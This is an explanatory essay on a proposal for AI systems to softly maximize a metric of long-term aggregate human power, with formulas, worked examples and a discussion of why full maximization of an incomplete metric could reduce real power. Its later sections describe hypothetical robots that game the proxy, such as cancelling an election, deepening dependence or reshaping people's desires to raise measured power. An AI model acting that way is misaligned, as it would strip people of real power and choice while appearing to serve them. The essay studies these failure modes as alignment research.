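# Soft rather than full maximization of aggregate human power

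## An AI system whose objective is human power

Soft maximization of aggregate human power is a proposed way for an advanced AI system to choose its actions. The system estimates how each available action would change people's ability to attain whatever goals they might have, now and later, giving extra weight to those who can attain least. It then favours actions that score well, without always taking the one that scores best. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, developed the idea in two papers. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gave the first version, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) rebuilt it on a list of axioms.

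Heitzig and Potham make human power itself the objective of the AI system, which they call the robot whether or not it has a body. They do this partly because they worry that automated decision making could gradually take control away from people, and partly because they follow the economist Amartya Sen, whose capability approach judges welfare by what people are able to do and be.

### Possible goals instead of actual ones

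Many proposals for a helpful AI system start from what people want. In an assistance game, for instance, the robot is at first uncertain about a person's utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and learns it through interaction. Heitzig and Potham object that human goals change, that different goals can explain the same behaviour, and that any prediction of goals remains uncertain. Their robot therefore forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. It estimates how well a person could attain each of a wide range of possible goals and tries to raise that ability across the range.

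Their working hypothesis is that such a robot would be useful as well as safe. They also describe a middle course, in which the robot weights the possible goals by what it has learned about the person. The faster it learns, the more it resembles an ordinary assistant.

The robot plans with a world model, which describes the possible states of the world, the actions the robot and each person can take in each state, and the probability that a given combination of actions leads from one state to another. In the theory, the number of states is finite and no history returns to an earlier state, so every history ends. A goal is a set of states. For example, the goal "the door is open" is the set of all states in which the door is open, and a person attains it when the world enters one of them. Every state must belong to at least one possible goal.

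The world model also needs a model of human behaviour, which gives the probability of each action a person might take in a given state if they had a given goal. This model can include mistakes, habits and social norms. One version in the 2026 appendix combines habit with deliberate choice, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. The robot no longer has to guess what someone wants, but it must predict how a person with a given goal would act, and errors in that prediction carry through to everything calculated from it.

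### From goals to individual power

The calculation starts with one person and one goal. Goal-attainment capability, C, equals 1 if the person has already attained the goal and 0 if the world's history ends with the goal unattained. Otherwise, it equals the expected capability at the next step multiplied by a discount factor γ_h slightly below 1. C is the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. With γ_h = 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps has a capability of about 0.90. A smaller γ_h shifts weight towards goals that are attainable soon. The probabilities depend on the person's modelled behaviour, the robot's behaviour, and everyone else's behaviour, averaged over the goals those others might have.

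Individual power, I, combines the capabilities for all of a person's possible goals into a number of bits:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

A free choice among k certain outcomes gives log₂ k bits, so two options give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits. The exponent ζ, always greater than 1, sets how strongly the formula favours goals the person can attain reliably over goals that depend on luck.

Suppose a person can choose between two coin tosses, each with two different possible outcomes, so that they can attain any of four outcomes with probability ½. If ζ were 1, this would count as 1 bit, the same as a choice between two certain outcomes. At ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, so the person has 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham think 2 is a natural value for ζ, partly because of a symmetry in simple one-shot choices. Full control over k outcomes gives +log₂ k bits, and at ζ = 2 pure chance over the same k outcomes gives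 −log₂ k.

Earlier work on AI systems that empower people mostly used a different measure, known as empowerment, which is roughly how much information a person's actions carry about the state of the world that follows. This measure ignores people's goals and doesn't account for human error. Researchers have also mostly applied it to a single user, which can reduce other people's empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes on small grids. The assistant was trained to help the user, with the user's empowerment as its basic objective, and the bystander's options were not part of that objective. In 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The study set aside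 objectives that combine both people's empowerment, so it is good evidence for the problem but does not show whether aggregation would solve it.

### Many people and many moments

Heitzig and Potham do aggregate. Present aggregate power, P, combines everyone's individual power at one moment:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The formula is easiest to read as a sum of penalties. With the parameter ξ set to 1, a person with no choice at all adds a penalty of 1, a person with 1 bit adds ½, a person with 2 bits adds ¼, and so on. P rises as the total penalty falls. Each further bit removes less penalty than the one before, and an extremely powerful person adds almost nothing to the total. A larger ξ protects the least powerful more strongly.

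Here are four cases with two people, Ann and Ben, at ξ = 1:

| Ann's power | Ben's power | Total penalty | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 | 0.68 bits |
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 bits |
| 0 bits | 10 bits | 1 + 0.001 = 1.001 | slightly below 0 |

In each of the first two rows, Ann and Ben have 4 bits between them. P is higher when they split the bits equally, even though they then have eight options in total (four each) instead of ten (two and eight).

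In the last two rows, Ann and Ben begin with one binary choice each, and the robot considers taking away Ann's to give Ben more options. Ann's penalty alone would then be 1, equal to their combined penalty before the change. Ben's penalty shrinks as he gains options but never reaches zero, so the new total exceeds 1 and P falls however many he receives, even 1,024 (ten bits).

At ξ = 1, this protection holds against gains to one other person who starts at 1 bit, but it can fail with two. Suppose a third person, Cem, also has 1 bit, so the total penalty is 1.5. If the robot removes Ann's choice and raises Ben and Cem to 3 bits each, the total drops to 1.25 and P goes up. More generally, Heitzig and Potham show that gains to k others, each starting at 1 bit, cannot make up for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. That means three others at ξ = 2 and seven at ξ = 3; ruling out the trade against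 a million beneficiaries would require a ξ of about 20. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and they defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights. But ξ = 1 is too weak to secure such a right for someone whose loss would benefit thousands of others a little.

The trade-offs are milder for people with many options. Heitzig and Potham calculate that, at ξ = 1, the robot could make up for taking one option from such a person by giving two more to someone equally powerful, or five more to someone with twice as many options.

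At ξ = 1, P can never exceed the power of the least powerful person, and adding a person lowers P unless that person's power is unlimited. P is therefore not a total in the everyday sense. Heitzig and Potham expect the approach to raise questions of population ethics, as welfare theory does.

Long-term aggregate power, L, extends the same construction over time and uncertainty:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^t · 2^(−ηP_t))^ρ]

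Here P_t is present aggregate power t steps from now, and E is the probability-weighted average over possible futures. Each moment contributes a penalty, as each person did before. The parameter η sets how strongly L favours steady power over a mixture of good and bad periods. The robot's discount factor γ_r reduces the weight of later moments, and a smaller value reduces it more. The parameter ρ sets the aversion to uncertainty, so a larger value penalises gambles with people's power more heavily. At ρ = 1 the robot can compute L state by state, working backwards from the ends of the possible histories.

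The robot's objective is to raise L. From here on, "the metric" means L as the robot computes it from its world model, which may differ from the power people really have.

### Full and soft maximization

For each available action, the robot can calculate the long-term aggregate power to expect afterwards, called the action score, Q. A robot that fully maximizes always takes an action with the highest score, even if the next one scores only a thousandth of a bit lower. A robot that softly maximizes chooses at random, with higher-scoring actions more probable. It usually takes an action that scores well, though often not the best one, and occasionally takes a poor one. The degree of maximization, β, sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows without limit, the behaviour approaches full maximization. Both robots use the same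 metric and differ only in how they choose.

Any action other than the top-scoring one scores lower on the metric, so the case for soft maximization has to come from outside the metric. In the abstract of a seminar talk with the same title as the first paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig acknowledged that a robot that fully maximized the metric would be "guaranteed" (his quotation marks) not to disempower humanity, but only relative to the robot's world model and the metric's definition of power.

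The 2025 paper gives two reasons for keeping β finite. First, a robot that sometimes tries other actions can learn from the results and improve its world model. Second, the metric may leave out some subtle but important aspect of power, which full maximization might then drive to a very bad state. In 2026 Heitzig and Potham raised the same concern about errors in the world model and described the choice of β as a balance of risks. If β is too low, the robot too often takes actions that it already rates as disempowering, and if β is too high, it takes actions that only seem empowering. They do not specify a value.

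Exploration should become a weaker reason for soft maximization as the world model improves. The risk that the metric's definition leaves out an aspect of power would remain, because more data about the world will not add the missing aspect to the metric.

### What changed between the two papers

Heitzig and Potham posted the first paper on 31 July 2025 and a revised version four days later. Heitzig gave a talk in the Guaranteed Safe AI seminar series on 9 October, according to *GSAI Seminar October 2025* (Lummis, 2025). The second paper came out in August 2026.

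Much of the difference is in the justification. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham defended the formulas one at a time as design choices, calling some "somewhat arbitrary". In 2026 they stated conditions that each measure should satisfy and proved that these determine most of the functional forms, though they still made a few pragmatic choices, such as the simple discounting in C. The 2025 paper uses W for individual power, and U and V for rescaled versions of what are now P and L. Setting the new uncertainty parameter ρ to 1 recovers the earlier long-term measure and, in different units, the earlier rule for choosing actions. The value of ξ, fixed at 1 in 2025, is now adjustable.

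The 2025 robot assumed that a person plans for the worst action the robot has not committed to avoiding. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption for the incentives it gives the robot, not for its realism. The 2026 theory instead takes a model of human behaviour as given and does not specify its content.

Only the first paper contains an experiment. Heitzig and Potham put a robot and one simulated person on a small grid, with the person's target square behind a locked door. The robot did not know the target and treated every open square as a possible goal. It learned by trial and error while β rose from 1 to 5, and in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Because there was only one person on the grid, the experiment could not test the aversion to inequality. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves empirical validation to a companion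 paper. Its predictions are also slightly more cautious, as its list of likely behaviours omits "not disempower humans (by definition)", which was on the 2025 list.

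## How the soft policy picks an action

In each state it reaches, the robot scores every available action, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one action at random using those probabilities. Together, the probabilities make up its policy, written π.

### From scores to probabilities

Suppose a robot has three possible actions, one person to help and one step left before the history ends. With ξ, η and ρ set to 1, long-term aggregate power L is the person's own power in bits. If the robot unlocks a door, the person will certainly have 3 bits. If it does nothing, they will have 2. It can also lend them an unreliable car, which leaves them with 4 bits if it runs and 0 if it breaks down, each with probability ½.

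The robot converts each possible outcome into a penalty, 2^(−L), averages the penalties and converts the average back into bits. The result is the action score:

Q = −log₂ E[2^(−L)]

The car's average penalty is (1/16 + 1)/2 = 0.53, which gives a score of 0.91 bits. The person would average 2 bits, the same as if the robot did nothing, but the gamble scores more than a bit lower than doing nothing.

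In the 2026 version, the probability of an action is proportional to 2 raised to the power of β times its score:

π(a) ∝ 2^(βQ)

The robot calculates 2^(βQ) for each action, which is that action's weight, and divides by the sum of all the weights so that the probabilities add up to 1. Machine-learning researchers call this a Boltzmann or softmax policy. For the three actions, it gives:

| Action | Average penalty | Score Q | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
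|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the door | 0.125 | 3 bits | 33% | 57.6% | 96.9% |
| Do nothing | 0.25 | 2 bits | 33% | 28.8% | 3.0% |
| Lend the car | 0.53 | 0.91 bits | 33% | 13.6% | 0.07% |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. An action that scores one bit higher than another is 2^β times as likely, so at β = 5 the odds are 32 to 1. A difference of two bits gives odds of 1,024 to 1, and a tenth of a bit gives 1.4 to 1.

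The 2025 paper has what looks like a different rule, a power law:

π(a) ∝ (−Q)^(−β)

In this formula Q is minus the expected penalty that follows the action, so it is not in bits. If D is that expected penalty, the 2025 rule gives each action a weight of D^(−β). An action with ten times the expected penalty of another is a tenth as likely at β = 1 and 1/100,000 as likely at β = 5. The 2026 score is −log₂ D, and 2^(−β log₂ D) also equals D^(−β), so the two rules give the same probabilities at ρ = 1, the only case the earlier theory covers. (The 2025 version also multiplies every D by the robot's discount factor, which cancels out.) In the supplement to the first paper, Heitzig and Potham implement the power law by applying a softmax to −log(−Q).

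### Why the rule depends on ratios

In 2026 Heitzig and Potham require only that an action with a higher score have a higher probability, and they adopt the Boltzmann policy as the most common rule of that kind. The 2025 paper has a more specific argument. If the robot learns of a risk it had not modelled, such as a storm with a 10% chance of defeating whatever anyone is trying to do, every goal-attainment capability is multiplied by 0.9, whichever action the robot takes. Heitzig and Potham think this should not change the policy.

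A common factor b lowers individual power by ζ log₂(1/b), which is 0.30 bits for the storm at ζ = 2. Present aggregate power falls by ξ times that amount, and long-term aggregate power by ξηρ times. Every action's score drops equally, so the differences between scores stay the same, and so do the probabilities.

A softmax applied directly to the expected penalties would not have this property. If two actions have expected penalties of 0.2 and 0.4, and β is 5, the power law favours the first by 32 to 1, while a softmax with weights of e^(−5D) favours it by 2.7 to 1. Halving everyone's capabilities multiplies both penalties by four when ζ = 2 (and ξ = η = ρ = 1). The power law's odds stay at 32 to 1, but the softmax's odds rise to 55 to 1, so the robot would become much more decisive only because everyone's prospects had got worse.

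If each action's weight depends continuously on its own score alone, only the exponential form passes this test, because the ratio of two weights must stay the same when both scores shift by the same amount. Full maximization also passes, as does any rule that uses only the ranking of the actions. The invariance is therefore a good reason to prefer the exponential form to other soft rules, but it gives no reason to prefer a soft rule to full maximization.

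Multiplying all the penalties by the same factor doesn't change the policy's odds of choosing each action, but adding the same amount to all of them does. Suppose there are 1,000 people with 3 bits each, and two actions that differ only in whether they leave one particular person with no choice at all. At ξ = 1, the total penalty is 125 after the harmless action and 125.875 after the harmful one. In the last step before the history ends, with β = 5 and η = ρ = 1, the odds in favour of the harmless action are 1.04 to 1. If that person were alone in the world, they would be 32,768 to 1. The other 999 people add the same penalty to both sides, which makes the relative difference much smaller. A fully maximizing robot would take the harmless action in either case.

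Delaying a harm can also weaken the policy's preference against it. Heitzig and Potham write that delays leave the differences between scores unchanged, and that this discourages disempowerment in the far future as well. The differences do stay the same when a delay lowers every capability by the same factor, but they shrink when a harm comes after a long period in which people's power is the same either way. Suppose one action keeps one person at 3 bits throughout a very long history, and another eventually reduces them to 0 bits permanently. With β = 5 and a robot discount factor of 0.99, the odds against the harmful action are 32,768 to 1 if the loss begins at the next step, about 570 to 1 if it begins 100 steps later, and 1.25 to 1 if it begins after 500 steps.

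Even the storm is not an exact case in the 2026 theory, because a person has always already attained at least one possible goal, and the person's capability for that goal stays at 1 in any weather.

### The number of actions

A 32-to-1 preference compares only two actions, so the robot can still often choose a worse action when there are many of them. Suppose the robot has a single best action and 1,000 others that each score 2 bits lower. At β = 5, each of the others has 1/1,024 of the best action's weight. Together they have about 0.98 times the best action's weight, so the robot takes one of them about 49% of the time. With a million such actions, it would take the best one about once in a thousand draws.

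Each doubling of the number of inferior actions cancels 1/β bits of the best action's advantage, or 0.2 bits at β = 5. In the example with 1,000 inferior actions, β would have to be about 8.3 to keep the chance of picking one of them at 1%. So a value of β that works well for a robot with five possible moves on a grid may be far too low for one that can write any of a million messages.

The underlying reason is that the rule has a hidden starting point. One can write a more general version with a baseline distribution p₀, which gives the probability of each action before the score favours any of them:

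π(a) ∝ p₀(a) · 2^(βQ)

Plain softmax is the case in which p₀ is the same for every action on the list. Nobody has to choose this baseline, unlike the trusted baseline that a quantilizer needs, but it depends entirely on how the world model divides behaviour into actions. A different division can change what the robot does even when the people and their power stay the same. If a robot can open a door or stay where it is, and both score the same, it opens the door half the time. If the world model lists opening it with the left arm and with the right arm as separate actions, the robot opens the door two-thirds of the time. Similarly, if agreeing to a request scores one bit higher than refusing, the robot agrees 97% of the time at β = 5, but only half the time if the model lists 32 wordings of the refusal and one of the agreement.

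Heitzig and Potham recognize this problem for goals. A goal that the model splits into many variants counts for more than one left whole, which could distort the metric or let someone manipulate it. They describe an alternative in which the set of goals follows directly from the set of states, and they say independent critics should examine the world model's level of detail. For actions, the natural repair would be to set fixed baseline weights and make the variants of an action share its weight. Someone would then have to decide which actions are variants of one another and how much weight each group deserves.

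### Randomness as a second objective

One can also read the softmax rule as full maximization of something other than the score. Let H be the entropy of the policy, which measures its randomness in bits:

H = −Σ π(a) log₂ π(a)

H is zero if one action is certain and log₂ n if n actions are equally likely. The soft policy is the one that maximizes

β · E[Q] + H

where E[Q] is the average score under the policy. To see why, call the sum of all the weights Z and the softmax policy π*, so that π*(a) = 2^(βQ)/Z. Then βQ = log₂ Z + log₂ π*(a), and for any policy π,

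β · E[Q] + H = log₂ Z − Σ π(a) log₂ (π(a)/π*(a))

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when π is the same as π*, so no other policy can do as well as π*.

In this reading, one more bit of randomness makes up for a loss of 1/β bits of average score, which is 0.2 bits at β = 5. A thousand actions offer up to about 10 bits of randomness, enough to make up for a loss of 2 bits of score, which is why a 2-bit advantage made so little difference in the example above.

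The metric has no term that rewards randomness. The entropy term comes from the selection rule alone, and in the first paper Heitzig and Potham use the entropy of the robot's own policy only to train one neural-network version of it. The expression also averages scores in bits, whereas the metric averages penalties and so gives more weight to a small chance of a very bad outcome. For the robot with three actions (unlocking the door, doing nothing and lending the car) at β = 1, the average score is 2.43 bits, but the same random mixture of actions would score 2.21 bits under the metric.

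### Other parameters that harden the choice

The value of β does not settle how soft the robot is. For one person and one remaining step, L equals ξηρ times the person's power I, so an action that leads to I for certain has a weight of

2^(βξηρ · I)

Since 2^I is the effective number of goals the person can attain, the weight is that number raised to the effective exponent βξηρ. The same exponent applies to many people and many steps if one action gives everyone the same number of extra bits at every moment.

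In the 2025 grid experiment, β ended at 5, with ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and ρ in effect 1, so the effective exponent was 5.5. An action that doubled the person's effective number of goals was therefore about 45 times as likely as one that left it unchanged. With ξ at 3 and everything else unchanged, it would be about 93,000 times as likely. At ξ = 20, roughly the value needed to stop small gains to a million people from outweighing one person's last choice, the exponent would be 110, and an action that added just 10% to the effective number of goals would be about 36,000 times as likely as one that added nothing. Raising ξ for fairness without changing β would therefore bring the robot close to full maximization.

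They could lower β to 0.25, which brings the exponent back to 5.5. The robot would then treat a single person exactly as before, but it would treat a crowd differently. In the example of 1,000 people with 3 bits each, the odds against taking away one person's choices would rise from 1.04:1 to about 14,000:1, because at ξ = 20 the penalties of the other 999 are too small to mask the loss. Inequality aversion and the degree of maximization are therefore not interchangeable, and a value of β means little without the values of ξ, η and ρ.

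The reliability parameter ζ also matters when an action changes a person's chances of reaching goals rather than the number of goals within reach. If the action multiplies all the person's capabilities by the same factor, its weight is multiplied by that factor to the power βξηρζ. This exponent is 11 in the experiment, so doubling every chance gives odds of 2,048 to 1 in favor of the action.

### The robot's own later choices

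People's capabilities often depend on what the robot will do next, so they reflect its actual policy, including the randomness. Suppose a person can reach any of eight rooms, but only if the robot opens a door at the next step. If the robot is certain to open it, the person has 3 bits of power (ignoring the discount for delay). If it opens the door with probability 0.97, the person's capability for reaching each room is 0.97, and at ζ = 2 they have 2.91 bits. With a probability of ½, they have only 1 bit.

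A softer robot helps less reliably, which lowers measured human power immediately, before the robot has made any mistake. The calculation is also circular, because the scores depend on the capabilities, the capabilities on the policy, and the policy on the scores. Heitzig and Potham relate this to performative reinforcement learning, the study of systems whose policy affects the reward they are trained on. If no history returns to an earlier state, the robot can avoid this circularity by working backwards from the final states. It calculates power there, uses the result to score the actions one step earlier, derives its policy and then the capabilities for that step, and repeats the process until it reaches the present.

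A robot that calculates in this way allows for its own later mistakes. In the supplement to the first paper, Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that opens a series of boxes containing switches and gives a person the ones that person can use. Some of the other switches would destroy the world, and with finite β, the robot has some probability of flipping one. If these switches become more common from box to box, the expected loss from opening the next box eventually exceeds the gain, and the robot does better to leave it closed. With a smaller β, this happens sooner, but the robot is also more likely to open the box anyway.

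Heitzig and Potham suggest a variant with two values of β, a small one for calculating the scores and a larger one for choosing the action. The robot would then plan as if it acted more randomly than it does. The drawback is that the metric would understate how far people can rely on the robot.

The neural-network version described in the same supplement errs in the other direction. When it learns how much long-term power follows an action, it assumes that the robot will take the best action at the next step, whereas the theory averages over the actions the soft policy might choose. At least in that part of the calculation, the robot would ignore the chance that it will later choose a worse action.

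### Learning and computation

Heitzig and Potham also have technical reasons to keep β finite. The most familiar is exploration, which explains why β was low at the start of training better than it explains why β should have stayed at 5 at the end. In the experiment, exploration came both from softness and from a separate exploration bonus that shrank over time.

Softness also keeps the policy from changing abruptly while the robot learns. Suppose the robot estimates that one action is 0.01 bits worse than another, and after an update estimates that it is 0.01 bits better. Full maximization would raise that action's probability from zero to 100%, while the soft policy at β = 5 would raise it only from 49.1% to 50.9%. Because human capabilities depend on the robot's policy, a sudden change in behaviour also changes the power that the robot is trying to estimate. Heitzig and Potham therefore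 prefer softmax to the common ε-greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest estimated score except for a fixed share of random choices, and so can also change abruptly. With softmax, the change in probabilities is at most proportional to the change in scores, with a constant of proportionality that grows with β. They still warn that this stage of learning may fail to converge.

Although the soft policy's probabilities change smoothly, a robot that draws a new action at every step may still go back and forth between two nearly equal actions. The essay *we can do better than argmax*, about choosing between charitable causes, argues that always backing the top option leads to costly switching when two options are nearly equal, and proposes softmax instead. A funder can follow that advice by dividing a budget in the softmax proportions, but a robot that can do only one thing at a time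 cannot divide its actions that way.

In a world without cycles, the equations have a single solution at any finite β, because calculating backward from the end determines each value in turn. If states can recur, the robot cannot start from the end, and several policies may each be consistent with the capabilities they produce. The solution is still unique at β = 0, because the robot then acts uniformly at random whatever the scores are, and this policy determines the rest. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that one could follow this solution as β rises from 0 to the desired value, which would pick out one policy as the principal one.

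An example in the paper's own supplement gives a reason for doubt. The robot is passive, and a single softly choosing person can either stay in a good state or leave it for ever. If the person expects to leave by mistake before long, staying looks less valuable, so they take less care to stay, and the expectation proves correct. Expecting to stay can be self-fulfilling in the same way. For some values of the person's own degree of maximization there are three solutions, and the one that starts at zero eventually folds back, so it can't be followed further just by raising the parameter. Softness creates the extra solutions here, since a fully maximizing person would just stay. Uniqueness at β = 0 therefore makes it a convenient starting point but gives little reason to prefer a moderate β.

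The last technical reason concerns planning over a limited horizon. If the robot looks only H steps ahead, its estimate of long-term power will contain an error. For N people, Heitzig and Potham derive an upper bound on it of approximately

γ_r^H · 2βN^(2η) / (ε_X^(2ξη) · ε_Q · (1 − γ_r)³)

The bound applies to the negative 2025 quantity, not to bits. It grows in proportion to β but shrinks exponentially as the horizon lengthens. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot can offset a doubling of β by looking about 69 steps further ahead. That is a modest increase for a system with enough computing power, so the bound gives only a weak reason to keep β low.

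The two ε terms are more troublesome. They are small constants that the robot adds to each person's effective number of goals and to the expected penalty, to keep the formulas from becoming too steep near zero. The invariance to a common factor holds exactly only if both constants are zero, and then the bound is infinite. Heitzig and Potham offer an alternative that restores the invariance in the choice of action and removes ε_Q from the bound, though ε_X remains. It divides each score by the gap between the best and the worst score before applying the softmax:

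π(a) ∝ exp(βQ / (max Q − min Q))

But this fixes the odds of choosing the best action over the worst at e^β, or 148 to 1 at β = 5, whether the worst action is a slight inconvenience or a catastrophe. Adding one catastrophic action to the list would also widen the gap between the best and worst actions, so the robot would choose more evenly among the others.

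## Why full maximization of the metric could reduce real power

The danger that full maximization will sacrifice some unmeasured aspect of power is central to the case for soft choice, but Heitzig and Potham spend only a sentence or two on it in each paper. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The metric leaves out part of people's real power.
2. This part competes with the measured part for resources, so that beyond some point more of one means less of the other.
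3. The robot is capable enough to go past that point.
4. The loss of unmeasured power eventually outweighs the gain in measured power.

A fully maximizing robot pursues any gain in the metric, however small, regardless of losses that the metric does not record. If the four premises hold, this leaves people with less real power than a more moderate robot would, and perhaps with less than they had at the start.

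The first premise is the easiest to defend, and Heitzig and Potham accept that it is "almost certainly" true. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the objectives of AI systems with contracts, which routinely leave things out because complete ones would be impossible or too expensive to write and enforce. It concludes that designers should expect and plan for a permanent gap between an AI system's objective and what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points to the same branch of economics, which studies how an agent who optimizes something measurable can drift away from what the employer wanted. Whether the other three premises hold depends on the case.

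### An example with 14 units

Suppose a robot has 14 units of some resource to spend on one person. It spends x units on options that the metric counts and y units on options that the metric misses, and each unit adds one option. The person starts with one option of each kind, so they have no choice to make. Measured power is then log₂(1 + x) bits and unmeasured power is log₂(1 + y) bits. If the person can combine any option of one kind with any option of the other, they have (1 + x)(1 + y) combinations, so their total power is the sum of the two.

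With one step left and ξ, η and ρ set to 1, the soft rule gives each of the 15 possible splits a weight of (1 + x)^β. The average results are:

| How the robot chooses | Measured power | Unmeasured power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split (x = y = 7) | 3 bits | 3 bits | 6 bits |
| At random (β = 0) | 2.68 | 2.68 | 5.37 |
| Softly, β = 1 | 3.24 | 2.13 | 5.37 |
| Softly, β = 5 | 3.71 | 1.14 | 4.85 |
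| Full maximization (x = 14) | 3.91 | 0 | 3.91 |

The equal split leaves the person with 64 combinations, and full maximization leaves them with 15. When the robot moves the last unit from y to x, it adds 0.1 bits of measured power but removes 1 bit of unmeasured power.

Whether full maximization reduces the person's power depends on where they start. Someone who already has the equal split loses about 2 bits, while someone who starts with nothing gains almost 4. A robot could also offset the loss by increasing the resource. With 63 units, all spent on x, the person would have 6 bits again, although this assumes that more measured options adequately replace the lost ones.

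Random choice beats soft choice at β = 5 in this example because every split uses all 14 units, so whatever the robot doesn't spend on x goes to y, which increases the kind of power that the metric misses. In most real situations, a random action is more likely to waste resources than to spend them on something valuable but unmeasured. If the robot also had 1,000 ways to waste all 14 units, random choice would average only 0.08 bits. Soft choice at β = 5 would still average 4.85 bits, because each wasteful action has a very small weight. With a million wasteful actions, soft choice would average 3.38 bits, which is worse than full maximization.

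### Power that the metric misses

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they did not investigate people's ability to influence *other* people's capabilities and power. They leave this to future work that would combine game theory with studies of how people actually behave.

The gap matters when one person's options depend on another's goodwill. Suppose Ben can do many things, but only as long as his employer, Ann, doesn't stop him. If she would stop him under one in a hundred of the goals she might have, each of his capabilities falls from 1 to 0.99, and at ζ = 2 he loses only 0.03 bits. The metric counts Ann's power over Ben the same way as a small risk of bad weather. A robot could therefore make Ben very dependent on Ann for a slight gain elsewhere.

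The metric also omits power that people hold only as a group, and it can rise when they lose that power. Suppose 1,001 voters choose between two candidates, and each voter's possible goals are that one candidate or the other wins. To any one voter, each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. A voter who wants a particular candidate to win therefore gets that result with a probability of 51.3%. At ζ = 2, this gives each voter −0.93 bits. If the robot cancels the election and appoints one of the candidates, one goal becomes certain and the other impossible, which raises each voter's value to 0 bits.

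So every voter gains almost one bit of measured power when the electorate loses its only choice. This occurs at any ζ above about 1.04, because the metric rewards reliable outcomes. The metric assigns no value to the vote itself, though a robot that looked further ahead might still keep the election if it expected an unelected leader to restrict what people could do later.

In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative in which the robot also calculates the power of every group of people to attain collective goals, and includes it in present aggregate power. This would help because the electorate as a whole can bring about either result, so it has 1 bit of power before the robot cancels the election and none afterwards. But the number of groups makes this difficult, since 30 people can form more than a billion.

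The metric doesn't depend on people's actual goals, so it doesn't measure their ability to form their own. If a robot persuaded everyone to want the same thing but left them as able as before to achieve other goals, their measured power would not change. Many people would say that someone whose desires had been engineered had lost an important kind of power.

### Errors in the model and in the list of goals

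Even a metric that covered every aspect of power could mislead the robot if its inputs were wrong. Heitzig and Potham warn that a faulty world model could be "convenient" but inaccurate, leading to "wishful thinking", especially about how people behave.

One of their own examples shows how this could happen. A robot decides how many options, k, to offer a person who wants one of them and sometimes picks another by mistake. In their model, the person picks the right one with probability

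e^(β_h) / (e^(β_h) + k − 1)

where β_h measures how reliably the person chooses what they want. At ζ = 2, the robot does best to offer about e^(β_h) − 1 options. Suppose β_h is really 2, but the robot believes it is 4. It then offers 54 options and expects the person to pick the right one 51% of the time, which would give them 3.8 bits. In fact they succeed 12% of the time and have −0.3 bits. With six options, they would have had 1.1 bits.

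Here the robot has the right formula for power but a wrong belief about the person. Observing the person would correct that belief, provided the robot looks at how often people get what they want and not just how many options they have.

The list of possible goals is another source of error. Suppose it contains 60 goals that differ only in the colour of a person's front door, and four that concern where the person lives and works. If the robot can guarantee a free choice among either set, but not both, the choice of door colour scores 5.9 bits and the choice of where to live and work scores 2. A fully maximizing robot would therefore guarantee the choice of door colour. Soft maximization hardly helps, because at β = 5 the odds that the robot does the same are about 760,000 to 1.

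More observation wouldn't correct this error, since the robot may already understand front doors perfectly. Someone has to judge that 60 colours do not amount to 60 significant choices. Heitzig and Potham's alternative of treating every possible state as a goal removes the separate list, but whoever decides how finely the world model divides up states then has to make that judgement.

### What Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved

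Both of Heitzig and Potham's papers cite *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which mathematically models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute raises the person's utility but uses up a limited resource, and each attribute has a minimum level. The robot changes the world gradually and, given enough time, raises its objective as far as the resource allows.

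Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resource on an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which this outcome is very bad. Suppose that, for each level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then pursuing any incomplete objective of the kind the theorem covers will eventually reduce the person's utility to any given level or below it, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the robot's objective never settles, utility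 may recover temporarily between these falls. The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, the robot can pursue at least one incomplete objective to the limit while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

A simpler set of assumptions guarantees compactness: utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, every attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resource per unit, and the extra utility per unit of resource falls towards zero as an attribute increases. These are fairly ordinary assumptions about diminishing returns.

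Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the objective. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the same happens with any other pair of attributes. The resource constraint is that the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with 5 of each. If no quantity can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each attribute in its objective and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. This loss is substantial but limited, and an unlimited loss would require a much lower floor on the quantities.

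### Whether the theorem applies to power

The example with 14 units has the same structure as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, except that y cannot go below zero. When y is zero, the person still has one unmeasured option, so the total cannot drop below 3.91 bits. The loss would be unlimited only if 1 + y could get arbitrarily close to zero.

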